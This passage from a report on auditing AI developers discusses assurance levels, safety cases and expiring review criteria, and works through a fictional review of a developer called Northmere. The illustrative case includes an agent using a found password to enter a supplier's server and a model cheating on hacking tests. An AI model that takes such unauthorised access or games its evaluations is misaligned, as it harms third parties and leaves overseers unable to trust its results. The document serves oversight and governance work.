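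| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Auditors would need more evidence for a higher level. INPO's teams already interview staff, watch work and read internal records, so a similar review of an AI developer could probably supply much of the evidence AAL-2 requires.

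Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry, so they want a standard process that still lets auditors choose their methods, set their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. They also recommend a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. But this flexibility depends on good auditors, and the field would have to train many of them quickly.

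To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to be free of commercial influence and to observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditing job. A peer reviewer on loan from a rival developer would meet neither condition. Peer review is therefore a poor substitute for an audit when outsiders need to rely on the result, though engineers may speak more frankly to a peer who cannot publish what they say.

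A peer-review body could still borrow the idea of assurance levels and label each finding with the kind of evidence behind it. A shutdown that the review team timed deserves more confidence than a shutdown procedure that the developer only described. These labels would reduce the risk of false assurance.

### Writing criteria that can change

Criteria that set objectives but leave the methods open, as the nuclear documents do, make it harder to compare developers. Two developers can contain their agents with different safeguards that have no common scale, so any ranking depends on the reviewer's judgement.

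In a **safety case**, the developer chooses even the evidence. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this agent cannot cause serious harm during testing", and breaks it into smaller ones, for example that the agent cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will catch an attempt, and that staff can stop the agent in time. It then supports each with evidence and states its assumptions. Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have begun to adopt the idea.

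The weak point is often an assumption that connects the pieces. Suppose that each of the three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But suppose that a single fault, such as a wrong network setting, disables all of them one time in 100. The combined rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

That is 11 times as high, although the evidence for each safeguard might look the same. A prescribed test of the sandbox alone would not reveal this. To make a good safety case, somebody would have to argue that the failures were independent.

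A bad safety case can hide dangers in a large volume of documentation. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Replacing a checklist with an argument therefore doesn't prevent box-ticking. A review body could require the developer to pay someone to attack the argument before the visit, and could read that person's objections first. Comparing developers would still be difficult, because each might structure its argument differently and the most persuasive writer would have an advantage.

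**Ungraded first reviews** limit the damage from badly worded criteria. INPO called its early visits pilots for much the same reason. An ungraded round also lets a reviewing body send two teams to each developer and measure how often they agree. With 32 criteria and five developers, it would collect 160 pairs of judgements, four times as many as in the earlier invented example. At the same rate of agreement, the 95% interval for kappa would narrow from 0.04–0.71 to about 0.20–0.54. That interval is still wide, and it understates the uncertainty because judgements about the same company are related. But the round would show whether the criteria as a whole were ready for grading.

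Executives may pay less attention to an ungraded review, and customers and regulators would learn little from it. Developers could try to keep the pilot going indefinitely. The body should therefore decide before the first visit what level of agreement would end the pilot, and what it will do if the teams do not reach it.

**Expiry dates** help prevent rules from surviving only because nobody gets round to removing them. If a criterion ends after six months unless the body renews it, supporters have to make the case for keeping it. But a useful rule could lapse during an argument about its wording, so slow-changing security controls should have long terms or no automatic expiry.

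Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a sandbox could lapse when the developer puts a more capable model inside it, while a finding about the board's access to auditors might last for years. This fits their wider plan to examine culture and governance periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

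Criteria that expire often can make developers nearly impossible to compare. If a body visits five developers in months 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 of a two-year cycle and rewrites its criteria every six months, only the first two developers face the same edition. The body can then directly compare only one of the ten possible pairs. It could visit all five at about the same time, which would require more reviewers. It could also keep a few criteria unchanged throughout the cycle, as exam boards reuse some questions to compare one year's candidates with the next.

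Finally, a developer needs **a way to justify a different method**. The NRC's regulatory guides describe methods that its staff accept, but an applicant can use another method by showing that it meets the underlying requirement. An AI review body could do the same and publish the alternatives it accepts, with trade secrets removed, so that others can use them. This process takes experts' time, and a large company can write a better justification than a small one. If the body demands stronger evidence for a new method than it ever had for the approved one, the option will be unusable in practice. A fairer rule would require both methods to pass the same test.

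### An illustrative first set

The criteria below are illustrative and do not come from any existing body. They cover practices that reviewers could examine now, and none of the criteria would count towards a grade in the first round.

**Incident response objective:** the developer detects and stops agents that exceed their limits, warns the people they affect, and learns from incidents.

| Criterion | Expires after |
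|---|---|
| **Stopping.** The developer sets a time limit for stopping an agent that exceeds its limits and meets it in unannounced drills, including when a monitor fails. | 12 months |
| **Warning.** Anyone affected by an agent's action gets a prompt warning through a contact who can act on it. | 24 months |
| **Learning.** For each outside incident that the review body selects, the developer checks whether the same failure could happen in its own systems and corrects what it finds. | 24 months |

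**Model testing objective:** before release, the developer knows what a model can do well enough to choose suitable safeguards.

| Criterion | Expires after |
|---|---|
| **Records.** Someone outside the testing team could reconstruct every result used in a release decision and see how it changes under other reasonable scoring rules. | 24 months |
| **Elicitation.** Tests of dangerous capabilities use a set-up at least as strong as the best one available to customers, or the developer justifies a weaker one. | 6 months |
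| **Argument.** The developer writes down how the results support its decision, with the baseline, the margin for error and the result that would have changed the decision. | 12 months |

The stopping criterion includes monitor failure because the ten US incident practices call for it. The Vanguard USA reports that they recommend shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering. The elicitation criterion has the shortest term because developers keep adding features that can change a score. The argument criterion is close to a small safety case. Reviewers would check that the argument is complete but would not grade its conclusion.

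Suppose a team visits Northmere, a fictional developer that sells software agents. Northmere's managers have agreed to drills without knowing when they will happen.

| Criterion | Evidence | Finding | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Northmere's limit is 15 minutes. It stops the agent in 6, 9 and 70 minutes. In a fourth drill, with the monitor off, nobody notices for two hours. | Northmere cannot rely on stopping an agent when the monitor fails, and may be slow at night. | Whether the 70-minute delay was a slip or a habit |
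| Warning | An agent used a password it found to enter a supplier's test server but changed nothing. Northmere told the supplier nine days later. | The team cannot agree on one. | Whether the supplier was "affected", and whether nine days is "prompt" |
| Learning | After the attack on Hugging Face, Northmere searched its logs, found a folder that isolated agents could share, and closed it. | A strength | Whether one search was enough |
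| Records | In 100 attempts at hacking tasks, the model succeeded honestly 22 times and by cheating 19 times. Northmere reported only a score of 22%. | Northmere left out results that could have affected its decision. | Whether counting a cheat as a success is "reasonable" |
| Elicitation | Northmere tested the model without a memory feature that it sells to customers, and gave no reason. | The test may underestimate what customers can do. | Whether memory matters in tasks this short |
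| Argument | A memo gives the baseline and a margin, and states that a score above 35% would have delayed the release. | The argument is complete. | Whether the release was justified |

More work on site would resolve some of these disagreements. The 70-minute delay happened on a Sunday night, when the alert went to an engineer who had changed teams. One reviewer blames a single outdated rota entry. The other asks for the last 40 night-time alerts and finds that staff took more than 15 minutes to respond to 12 of them, which makes slow responses a recurring problem. The team could settle the question about memory by having Northmere run a sample of the tasks with and without the feature. If the scores were the same, that would justify Northmere's use of a weaker set-up.

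The scoring dispute matters more, because the result crosses Northmere's own threshold under one rule. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives 22 successes in 81, or 27%, and counting them as successes gives 41%. The reviewers can report that executives saw only the lowest figure without choosing between the rules. But they may disagree about whether a model that passes a hacking test by cheating has shown a skill an attacker could use, and the answer could differ by task.

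The review team could conclude that Northmere missed the incident response objective even though it did well on learning, because an agent that nobody can stop may do harm before anyone learns from the incident. Another team might give more weight to Northmere's good work after the Hugging Face attack. The body would have to record both judgements during the pilot and discuss them afterwards.

In the next edition, the body could address the supplier's case by replacing "anyone affected by an agent's action" with "the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission", and "prompt" with a number of days. Two teams rereading the Northmere file would then probably reach the same finding on that case. Rewording would not settle whether Northmere should have released the model, because its reviewers disagree about what the score means outside the test.
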